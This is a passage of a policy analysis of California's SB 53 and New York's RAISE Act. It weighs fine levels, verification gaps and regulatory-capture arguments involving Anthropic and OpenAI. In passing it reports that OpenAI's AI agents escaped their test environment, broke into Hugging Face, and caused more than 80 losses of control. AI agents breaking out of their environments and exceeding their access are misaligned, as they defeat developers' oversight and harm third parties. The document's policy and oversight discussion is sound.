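The size of the fine did not affect whether OpenAI reported the break-in to the state under SB 53. If the duty to report didn't apply, the expected penalty for saying nothing was zero, and would have been zero even if the maximum fine had been $1 billion. OpenAI still announced the incident eight days after the recorded activity ended, within the 15 days that SB 53 allows for incidents it covers. This counts in favor of voluntary disclosure, though Hugging Face had gone public first, so OpenAI may have had little choice.

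It is harder to say whether a larger fine would have made a difference in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI did nothing wrong if its reading of its framework is right, but if Midas is right, a higher maximum fine might have made the company's lawyers more careful before the release. No court has decided which reading is right and nobody has imposed a fine, so there is no way to tell from this release whether $1 million is enough. Eleven months is a short time for a complicated investigation, so a case may still come.

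The clearest failure was in verification. California learned of more than 80 losses of control by asking OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public. The state might not have asked otherwise. SB 53's routine reports did not have to include all of these incidents, and no inspector was there to find them.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) had identified much of this problem in January. It rated SB 53 "vague" on safety, accountability and governance. The gaps it listed included the lack of real-time monitoring, independent audits and a dedicated regulator.

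Verification worked better for published documents. Midas could compare OpenAI's reports with OpenAI's frameworks and point to specific differences, which is how transparency is supposed to work. But it could not test GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy the way OpenAI could, inspect the environment from which the agents later escaped, or make anyone decide whether its accusations were correct.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the most detailed defense of SB 53's approach. It describes how legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence. Companies know the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the reasons for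 them, while government bodies check what they say.

SB 53 does much more to trust companies than to check on them. It gives neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the Attorney General a right to test a model or inspect a company. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say California should go further. They say the state needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

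If SB 53 is mainly meant to produce evidence, it did poorly in an important test, the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators would want to know about such an event before writing stricter rules, yet OpenAI had no duty to report it.

One of the Carnegie report's writers now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has since joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people work on these questions. They don't make the report wrong, and its call for stronger checks would hardly suit a company trying to avoid them.

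### What governments did next

California's proposed fixes focus on wider duties and outside checks, while a New York bill would also raise fines sharply.

| Measure | Fines | Duties | Outside checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | No change to SB 53 | No new duties for developers | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| Expert recommendations (California) | No increase announced | Minimum standards, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown | Independent testing | Published 18 November 2026 |
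| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York) | Up to $1 million a day, then $3 million a day | Wider coverage and more reports | Yearly audits | Proposed |

Governor Newsom said in 2025 that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as ARI noted. The two bills he signed this September regulate auditors instead of developers. From 2029, anyone who checks whether an AI system's controls comply with California law will have to register with the state and meet independence rules, such as a ban on reviewing their own earlier work. Companies don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit can help reduce their liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

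Nine days later, Newsom ordered that some of the deadlines be brought forward by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to consider putting independent verifiers inside the companies and extending the definition of a critical safety incident to cover events like the Hugging Face break-in, as Random Lengths News reported in *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

The experts' recommendations go further than SB 53 in almost every way. The state would set minimum safety standards, so companies could no longer decide entirely for themselves what to promise. Models would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

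These changes would address the problems in the Hugging Face case much better than a higher fine. But they are only recommendations, and the Legislature would have to turn them into law.

New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November and that the Department of Financial Services has opened a portal for developers. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the act, according to the Ukrainian outlet Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. At its end-of-October run rate, Anthropic would take in that much revenue in a little over an hour, but the budget would pay for many specialists.

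The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would fine a company up to $1 million for each day of a first violation and $3 million for each day of a later one. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. Companies would have to report every quarter on research that AI carries out, and a senior officer would have to certify their filings.

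Daily fines would settle how to count a continuing violation, and they could also change a company's decision. In the earlier example, skipping a week of testing was worth about $2.2 million in profit to a company with $81 billion in annual revenue. If that counted as a week-long violation, the maximum fine would be $7 million, and even a one-in-three chance of paying it would slightly outweigh the profit. The yearly audits would also make detection more likely. But neither change would help with an incident that the law's definitions leave out.

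European Union law already provides for large fines, and the first case may come soon. In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about break-ins by their AI agents. It received their answers on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), from the French technology site KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

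The companies could argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't apply because it exempts research done before a model reaches the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't cover the testing phase but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could set off the first legal fights between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. So even the EU, whose fines are much higher than California's, may have trouble showing that its law covered the conduct.

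The July break-in is also little evidence of whether large fines deter companies, because the Commission could not impose them until 2 August. The escape on 20 September came after that date, but we can't tell from one incident how many others the threat of a fine prevented. The Commission has not fined either company.

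## What regulatory capture is, and whether industry agreement is a sign of it

A company's support for a law is only weak evidence that the company captured it. Companies support laws they have shaped to their own advantage, but they also support laws that cost them little or that they believe in. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of capture and some idea of what evidence would prove it.

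### What counts as capture

Scholars usually trace the idea of regulatory capture to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, though governments sometimes force it on them. Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control who can enter its market. It would prefer this to a cash subsidy, which would attract new firms that take a share of the money. One example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

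Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the research that followed, including models in which firms sway officials with information, threats or the prospect of a job. A later article, *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, follows Dal Bó in defining capture as regulated firms manipulating the authorities meant to supervise them. This definition fits agencies better than legislatures. California's agencies have few decisions to make under SB 53, so any capture by companies there would have happened while the law was being written.

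Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cover both. They define capture as an industry repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests, by its own intent and action. This can happen in the law itself or in how officials apply it. They say that an argument for capture should do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that critics could prove wrong
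- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Carpenter and Moss call the account of the public interest "defeasible". Anyone who claims that a law is bad for the public must also say what a good law would do, in enough detail for someone else to disagree.

New York's fines show how the test works. The maximum for a first violation fell from $10 million in an earlier version of the RAISE Act to $1 million in the final one. A critic could argue that the public interest requires a fine larger than the profit from skipping a week of safety tests, which was about $2.2 million in the earlier example, and that the cut therefore moved the law away from the public interest and towards the companies' interests. But the critic would still need evidence that the companies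 sought the cut and that their efforts helped cause it.

Many accusations of capture leave out that last step. Carpenter and Moss compare this with a murder in which neighbors heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The son is a reasonable suspect, but nobody should convict him on that evidence alone. They consider airline regulation the American case closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because companies' efforts to influence officials can be hard to document, but they think false diagnoses are much more common.

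Capture also comes in degrees. In the worst cases, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. In milder ones, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of a law that still does more good than harm. So even if companies did weaken SB 53, repealing it could leave the public worse off.

### Lobbying, compromise and expert advice

Lobbying becomes capture when it moves the law away from the public interest. That hasn't happened if a company lobbies against a duty and legislators keep it, or if they drop it because the company was right that it wouldn't work.

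Compromise is harder to distinguish from capture because both can produce the same text. If legislators remove an audit requirement because they expect the governor to veto the bill otherwise, the public gets less than it could have, but more than it would have got from a veto. But if the governor objected only because companies had lobbied for the change, the same compromise could be capture. Telling the two apart requires knowing why the legislators gave way and whether they could have passed something better.

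Relying on industry experts is often sensible. Reiss (2014) argues that the label "capture" hides the benefits of close cooperation, since companies often have information nobody else has and share it more willingly with a friendly regulator. This applies strongly to frontier AI, where developers know much more than outsiders about what their unreleased models can do. Legislators who refused to talk to them would probably write a worse law.

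The danger is that officials can't check what the companies tell them and gradually adopt the companies' view of the problem. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture, but only if the companies set out to shape officials' thinking and the public was worse off as a result.

### Two kinds of capture that look like opposites

In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain strict rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, as in Stigler's airline example. In weakening capture, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive", firms get rules loosened, narrowed or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss say concern in recent decades has mostly been about the weakening kind. The AI policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) also worried mainly about missing or weak regulation.

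The two kinds predict nearly opposite laws.

| | Entry-barrier capture | Weakening capture |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | High enough to frighten smaller rivals | Low, or rarely imposed |
| Thresholds | Low enough to cover small firms | High or narrow enough to leave out many firms or events |
| Costly duties, such as licenses and audits | Established firms want them | Established firms want them removed |
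| Lobbying | Large firms support a strict law, while startups oppose it | Large firms oppose a strict law and accept a softer one |

SB 53 looks much more like the second column. Its fines are low, its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and it doesn't require a license or an audit. These features make entry-barrier capture an unlikely explanation of the law, but they don't prove weakening capture, because cautious legislators could have written the same law without any pressure from companies.

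A critic therefore has to say which kind of capture they mean. Low fines can't support a claim that Anthropic used SB 53 to crush its smaller competitors. It is also odd to call the law too soft if it really does impose a crushing burden on startups.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture over these laws came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar". In October 2025, two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

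Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also told Sacks that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

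Others soon joined the dispute. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Anthropic, praised the company as "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who runs Anthropic's competitor xAI, endorsed Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to impose AI laws on the whole country.

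Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard but supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

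This reply is only partly convincing. Most of those startups build products on Anthropic's models, so the company has reason to want them to succeed. It has much less reason to protect a startup that trains a competing frontier model, and Sacks's theory is most plausible for such startups.

### What the $500 million exemption does to the charge

Amodei's better argument was that SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. He said Anthropic had supported this threshold to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it.

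This is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted SB 53 as an entry barrier. A startup below the limit doesn't have to write a safety framework and can't face the $1 million fine. A company trying to keep startups out of its market would be unlikely to ask the legislature to exempt them from the most expensive duties.

The law could still put startups at a disadvantage once they outgrow the exemption. Complying with a law often costs a large company little more than a small one, so compliance takes a larger share of the small company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just over the threshold, but only 0.006% for one with $81 billion in revenue. Even so, 1% of revenue would probably not stop a company that could afford to train frontier models.

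Technical thresholds also become outdated. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a threshold based on a model's characteristics will eventually catch smaller firms that can't easily comply, because today's frontier models soon become ordinary. Ball would regulate companies instead of models. SB 53 does some of both, and its revenue test prevents much of the harm Ball describes.

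The law could also help Anthropic against its larger competitors. Anthropic already published long safety documents, so it had less to change than a company that didn't. The exemption doesn't help xAI or Meta. But the public may need large competitors to be held to a reasonable safety standard, even if Anthropic benefits.

An exemption in one law also cannot answer everything Sacks said about state regulation, because he was complaining about many state laws, some of which may burden startups. To support his charge against Anthropic, one would have to show which of those laws the company sought and what it did to get them passed.

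Amodei had been open about another motive. He told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition" (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). If the company wanted the exemption partly to avoid this accusation, it was accused anyway, but startups got the same protection regardless of its motive.

### The charge fits Anthropic's later proposals better

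The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones. Sacks then accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) sided mostly with Amodei. Kahn noted that large restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small ones, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules.

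In September, Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together, with outside evaluators working in their offices. Sacks told them to go ahead without waiting for the government. If they demanded their preferred regulation first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

That is a fair challenge, but refusing to slow down unilaterally doesn't prove bad faith, since a company in an assurance game would refuse too. Amodei says Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, because it could cost the company a lot.

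On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation that would go far beyond SB 53. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, summarizes them. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed organizations would test it. The government could block the model's training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

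Entry-barrier capture is a more serious possibility here. The power to block a model is much like the power that kept new airlines out of the market. Whether it would protect Anthropic from new competitors depends on which companies need approval, how long approval takes and who does the testing. But the principles count against the idea that Anthropic wants weak rules, because a company that did would not propose giving the government this power.

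### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies and safety groups often support the same AI bills. The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983, using laws against Sunday alcohol sales as his example. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers supported the bans because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition from legal shops. The two groups didn't need to coordinate or like each other.

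In the AI version of this theory, safety groups are the Baptists and established developers are the bootleggers. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, makes this kind of case against Anthropic. It points out that two of the company's investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund AI safety groups. Experts from such groups would probably advise a new regulator, and the column predicts that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would supply the evaluators. It also argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb and startups can't, whereas legal liability grows with the harm a product does.

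The argument about audits has some force against a law that requires every developer to have them, but Illinois requires them only of large frontier developers. The funding ties are a good reason to insist on strict independence rules for auditors, but they don't show that a safety group's arguments are wrong. People who think AI could be catastrophic might well invest in a company they consider careful and also fund groups that share their fears.

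Yandle's story is also about strict rules. In the weakening kind of capture, the safety groups (the Baptists) want higher fines and the companies (the bootleggers) want lower ones. If both end up supporting a modest bill, the safety groups may have taken the best deal they could get.

Opponents of regulation can form such alliances too. People who sincerely fear that new rules will slow innovation may work with investors who would profit from having no rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a principled case that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench large companies and that courts can usually apply older, general laws instead. Technology investors can profit if this argument succeeds, but that doesn't make it false.

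### From agreement to capture, step by step

The claim that the AI laws' low fines are a product of capture often relies on an argument like this:

1. The industry agrees to the rule.
2. Companies agree only to rules that serve their interests.
3. A rule that serves the companies' interests works against the public's.
4. If a rule favors the companies over the public, the companies made it that way.

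Therefore, the companies captured the rule.

The industry's agreement varied by law. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, according to Nolan, and one company's endorsement can't show that the whole industry was happy with it. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois bill. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) reports that some companies supported weak safety rules and others opposed them, but that every American frontier company opposed strong ones to some degree.

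Companies tend to accept rules that serve their interests, but only in the sense that the rules are better for them than what they expect otherwise. A company might accept a law that costs it $10 million a year because it fears one that would cost $100 million.

A safety rule that helps large companies can also protect the public. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman, who built on Stigler's work, made this point about drug regulation. Requiring companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective favors established firms because the proof is expensive, but the requirement may still be good for patients on balance.

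Finally, companies may benefit from a law without having caused it. Legislators might have misjudged the risk, feared a veto, or copied a neighboring state. Stigler recommended inferring a law's true purpose from who gains and who loses. But almost every law benefits someone, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find them, as Carpenter and Moss point out, drawing on the economist Roger Noll.

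Carpenter and Moss also discuss an earlier case of inferring capture from industry agreement. American textile companies stopped asking for changes to workplace limits on cotton dust once the large firms had complied. In 1992, the economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed they stopped because the cost of compliance now kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a lack of opposition could also come from inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law, and they want far more evidence before blaming capture.

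### Other reasons to agree

Companies can have at least five motives for accepting a rule, and they leave different traces.

| Reason for agreeing | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The rule is cheap | Companies that already comply accept it, while the others object |
| It binds rivals | The company wants its rivals covered and the rule enforced against them |
| It wards off something stricter | Support grows when a stricter bill might pass and fades when that threat does |
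| It could lead to one national rule | The company asks Congress to adopt a similar rule in place of the state laws |
| The company believes in it | The company supports rules that would cost it money, and acts on them before it has to |

Several of these fit Anthropic. It said that SB 53 would formalize what it already did and hold other developers to the same duties. It also wanted a national standard, though it opposed a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years without replacing them. According to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, the other companies supported preempting state laws even without an adequate federal framework.

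Low compliance costs can't fully explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53, because OpenAI and Google also published safety frameworks and didn't endorse it. Anthropic must have had another reason, such as believing in the law, wanting to look responsible or hoping to bind its rivals.

Of the reasons an industry might support a law, warding off stricter rules comes closest to capture. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". An AI company could value a $1 million fine for the same reason. But Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney's letter doesn't prove that the railroads had captured the commission. It only shows that one interested observer expected the commission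 to be useful to them.

### How much an endorsement should count

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows why an endorsement reveals so little. In terms of odds, it is

*odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)*

*E* is a company's endorsement of the law, and *C* is the hypothesis that companies captured the law. *P(E | C)* is the chance that a company endorses the law if companies captured it, and *P(E | not C)* is the chance if they didn't.

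Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that companies captured a law, which is odds of 3 to 7. The numbers here are invented to show the reasoning. If companies did capture it, the chance that a leading company endorses it might be 90%. If they didn't, the chance might still be 60%, because the law requires little that the company doesn't already do. Dividing 90% by 60% gives 1.5, so an endorsement raises the odds of capture to 4.5 to 7, which is a probability of only 39%.

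The result depends mostly on how often companies endorse laws they haven't captured. Someone who thinks this happens only 10% of the time would multiply the odds by nine and end up with a 79% probability of capture. The 10% estimate might be reasonable for a law that would cost the company a lot of money, but not for one that mostly codifies the company's own practice. An endorsement of SB 53 from xAI, which had more to change, would have been more surprising than Anthropic's.

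Timing also matters, because companies that want to weaken a bill usually oppose it until they get their way. Support from the start is therefore weak evidence that industry has captured the process to weaken the bill. An endorsement is more suspicious if it comes after the company fought the bill and the legislature removed the duties the company disliked.

Some kinds of evidence would shift the odds much more. Each row below starts again from 30%.

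| Evidence | Chance if companies captured the law | Chance if they didn't | Probability of capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company endorses the law | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| The text of a weaker provision matches a company's private draft | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| Legislators drop a duty at a company's request and give no public reason | 50% | 5% | 81% |

If a law's wording matches a company's proposal, that isn't necessarily a sign of capture, because companies sometimes suggest better wording. Anthropic says openly that it proposed an early version of the revenue exemption, but the exemption doesn't reduce Anthropic's own duties. It would be far more troubling if a company had privately drafted text that narrowed the definition of a reportable incident.

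The wording of a law can also show whom it was meant to help. Stigler found that in the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railroads. Damage to the roads can't explain the difference, because the wear a truck causes doesn't depend on how many stations it serves.

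Dropping a duty without explanation is especially strong evidence of capture if the company asked for this privately while publicly praising strong regulation. The evidence is weaker if the company published its objections and independent experts agreed with them. Even the stronger evidence wouldn't prove capture, because legislators may have had a good reason that they didn't record. Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires showing that the public was worse off without the duty.

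## How the California and New York bills changed, and who asked for it

Legislators in California and New York cut the maximum fines in their frontier AI bills late in the process, under heavy pressure from the technology industry. California's committee analysis attributes the cut to opponents' concerns, not to the companies' existing good behavior. But the drafts also show that other concessions weakened the laws more than the smaller fines did.

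### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt, SB 1047, tied its penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. A developer whose model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could pay up to 10% of that cost for a first offense and 30% for a later one. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalties would have started at about $10 million and $30 million and risen as training became more expensive.

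The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 1047's other strict provisions in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53. The bill required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut the whole system down before they began training. It also required them to hire outside auditors and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have overseen all this, and the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.

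OpenAI and Anthropic were among the critics of SB 1047, according to a reposted news story from August 2024, *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Legislators responded by replacing possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowing the Attorney General's powers. Even so, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. In the passages the committee quotes, he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable" and did not object to the size of the penalties.

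Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to recommend a better approach. In their June 2025 report, they favored disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also called third-party risk assessment "essential" and advised against using developers' size to decide which ones to cover. Senator Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the report's recommendations.

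### What legislators removed from SB 53

By July 2025, SB 53 was already much weaker than SB 1047. It had no shutdown requirement, no new board and no ban on releasing dangerous models. The printed bill left the maximum fines blank.

On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill, with Wiener's agreement, and passed it 10–0. The amendments, described in the committee's July analysis, set the size of the fines and required yearly independent audits from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether a company followed its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough for compliance to be checked. Developers would have had to notify the state whenever a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds.

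Most of these additions were gone by 11 September. The committee's second analysis explains that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and lists the changes, which included:

- dropping the independent audits
- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- counting some incidents, such as the theft of model weights, only if they caused actual harm
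- ending the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections
- letting companies send their assessments of internal-use risks to the state confidentially instead of publishing them

The July version had reserved the $10 million maximum for the worst repeat offenders, so the cut in the fine was less dramatic than it sounds. In the table, "serious risk" means a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

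| Violation by a large developer | Maximum fine, July 2025 | Maximum fine, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without serious risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing without serious risk, or unknowing with serious risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum fine rose tenfold, to $1 million, for a company that knowingly failed to publish a report but endangered nobody, though a court would probably impose much less because the fine depends on severity. The change most benefited companies that knowingly endangered people more than once, which are also the companies for which a large fine is most needed. In the earlier example, skipping a week of tests was worth about $2.2 million in profit, so a $10 million fine could have deterred a second offense,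 but a $1 million fine can't.

### What the trade associations asked for

The July analysis reproduces a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Many of their requests match changes in the September text.

| Request in July | Result in September |
|---|---|
| Stop the Attorney General from redefining which developers the law covers | Granted |
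| Simplify the overlapping definitions of risk | Granted |
| Leave out risks from publicly available information | Granted |
| Require less detail in safety plans | Granted |
| Accept existing model cards as transparency reports | Granted |
| Stop defining contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules | Legislators went further and removed contractors' protection |
| Ban only intentional or reckless false statements | Partly granted: reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
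| Allow 60 days to fix a violation before any fine | Refused, and a 30-day grace period for minor first violations disappeared |
| Base coverage on a model's risk instead of its developer's size | Refused |

This is good evidence that the associations influenced the bill, although some of their points were sensible. A company shouldn't have to publish a plan so detailed that it helps thieves steal model weights. Legislators also went further on contractors than the letter, which proposed covering employees and contractors together under a different term.

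The associations' letter responded to a draft that specified no fine amount and required no audits, so it can't show who asked for the lower fine or the end of audits. In September, after the cut, the associations called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error "excessive" and still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. So they wanted lower fines, but it isn't clear who proposed $1 million.

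San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, tried to find out who had requested the September edits. Wiener's spokesman said the edits came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade association, and Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his office said it could not answer questions about individual edits. The Legislature later released letters sent to its committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener and his staff.

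The most specific account of a request from AI companies concerns whistleblowers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm that could result if insiders revealed trade secrets. The final law protects only safety staff. Gandhi took the companies' concern seriously and said the aim was a balance, but other early supporters of the bill, including the group Oakland Privacy, were disappointed.

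### Where the companies stood on SB 53

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labor unions, AI safety groups and the University of California supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright.

The July analysis does not list Anthropic as a supporter, but the September analysis does, so Anthropic registered its support after the bill had become weaker. Anthropic had spent $200,000 on lobbying, according to California records cited by San Francisco Public Press. In its letter of support, it praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

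This timing is somewhat suspicious, but it doesn't show that Anthropic asked for the cuts. One of them, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, went beyond Anthropic's proposal. The committee took the $100 million figure in the July version from a transparency plan that Anthropic had just published. Anthropic had nothing to gain from the increase, because its revenue was far above both figures.

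OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that OpenAI sent Newsom a letter that did not name the bill but argued that companies meeting federal or international standards should count as complying with state rules. The September text includes a narrow version of this idea, letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of the state's incident reporting if the federal rules are at least as strict.

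Google took no public position, while Meta launched a super PAC to resist AI regulation. After SB 53 became law, CPO Magazine's *California’s Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* described Meta and OpenAI as "seemingly making peace" with it. OpenAI soon had a practical reason to like California's law, because New York was considering a stricter one.

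### New York's fines fall twice

The RAISE Act, like SB 1047, initially based its fines on computing cost. The March 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), capped them at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15% for later violations. The Legislature replaced these percentages with fixed amounts before passing the bill on 12 June, and Governor Hochul then negotiated much lower amounts.

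| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of computing cost | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
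| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Main test of a developer's size | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |

The first change already helped the biggest companies. The fixed amounts were lower than the percentage-based fines for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing, since 5% of $200 million is $10 million. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million in June, and then to $1 million.

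New York's legislators also dropped the audit requirement and a section protecting whistleblowers before Hochul was involved. The text that passed, also published by the New York State Senate, contains neither. California's committee apparently missed this. In July, about five weeks after the legislators dropped the audit requirement, the committee cited it as a reason to add one to SB 53.

In December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with California's text almost word for word, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. In negotiations, legislators restored the 72-hour deadline, made companies describe their safety measures in more detail and got a new state office to oversee the law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They also got a $3 million maximum for repeat violations,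 although Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes.

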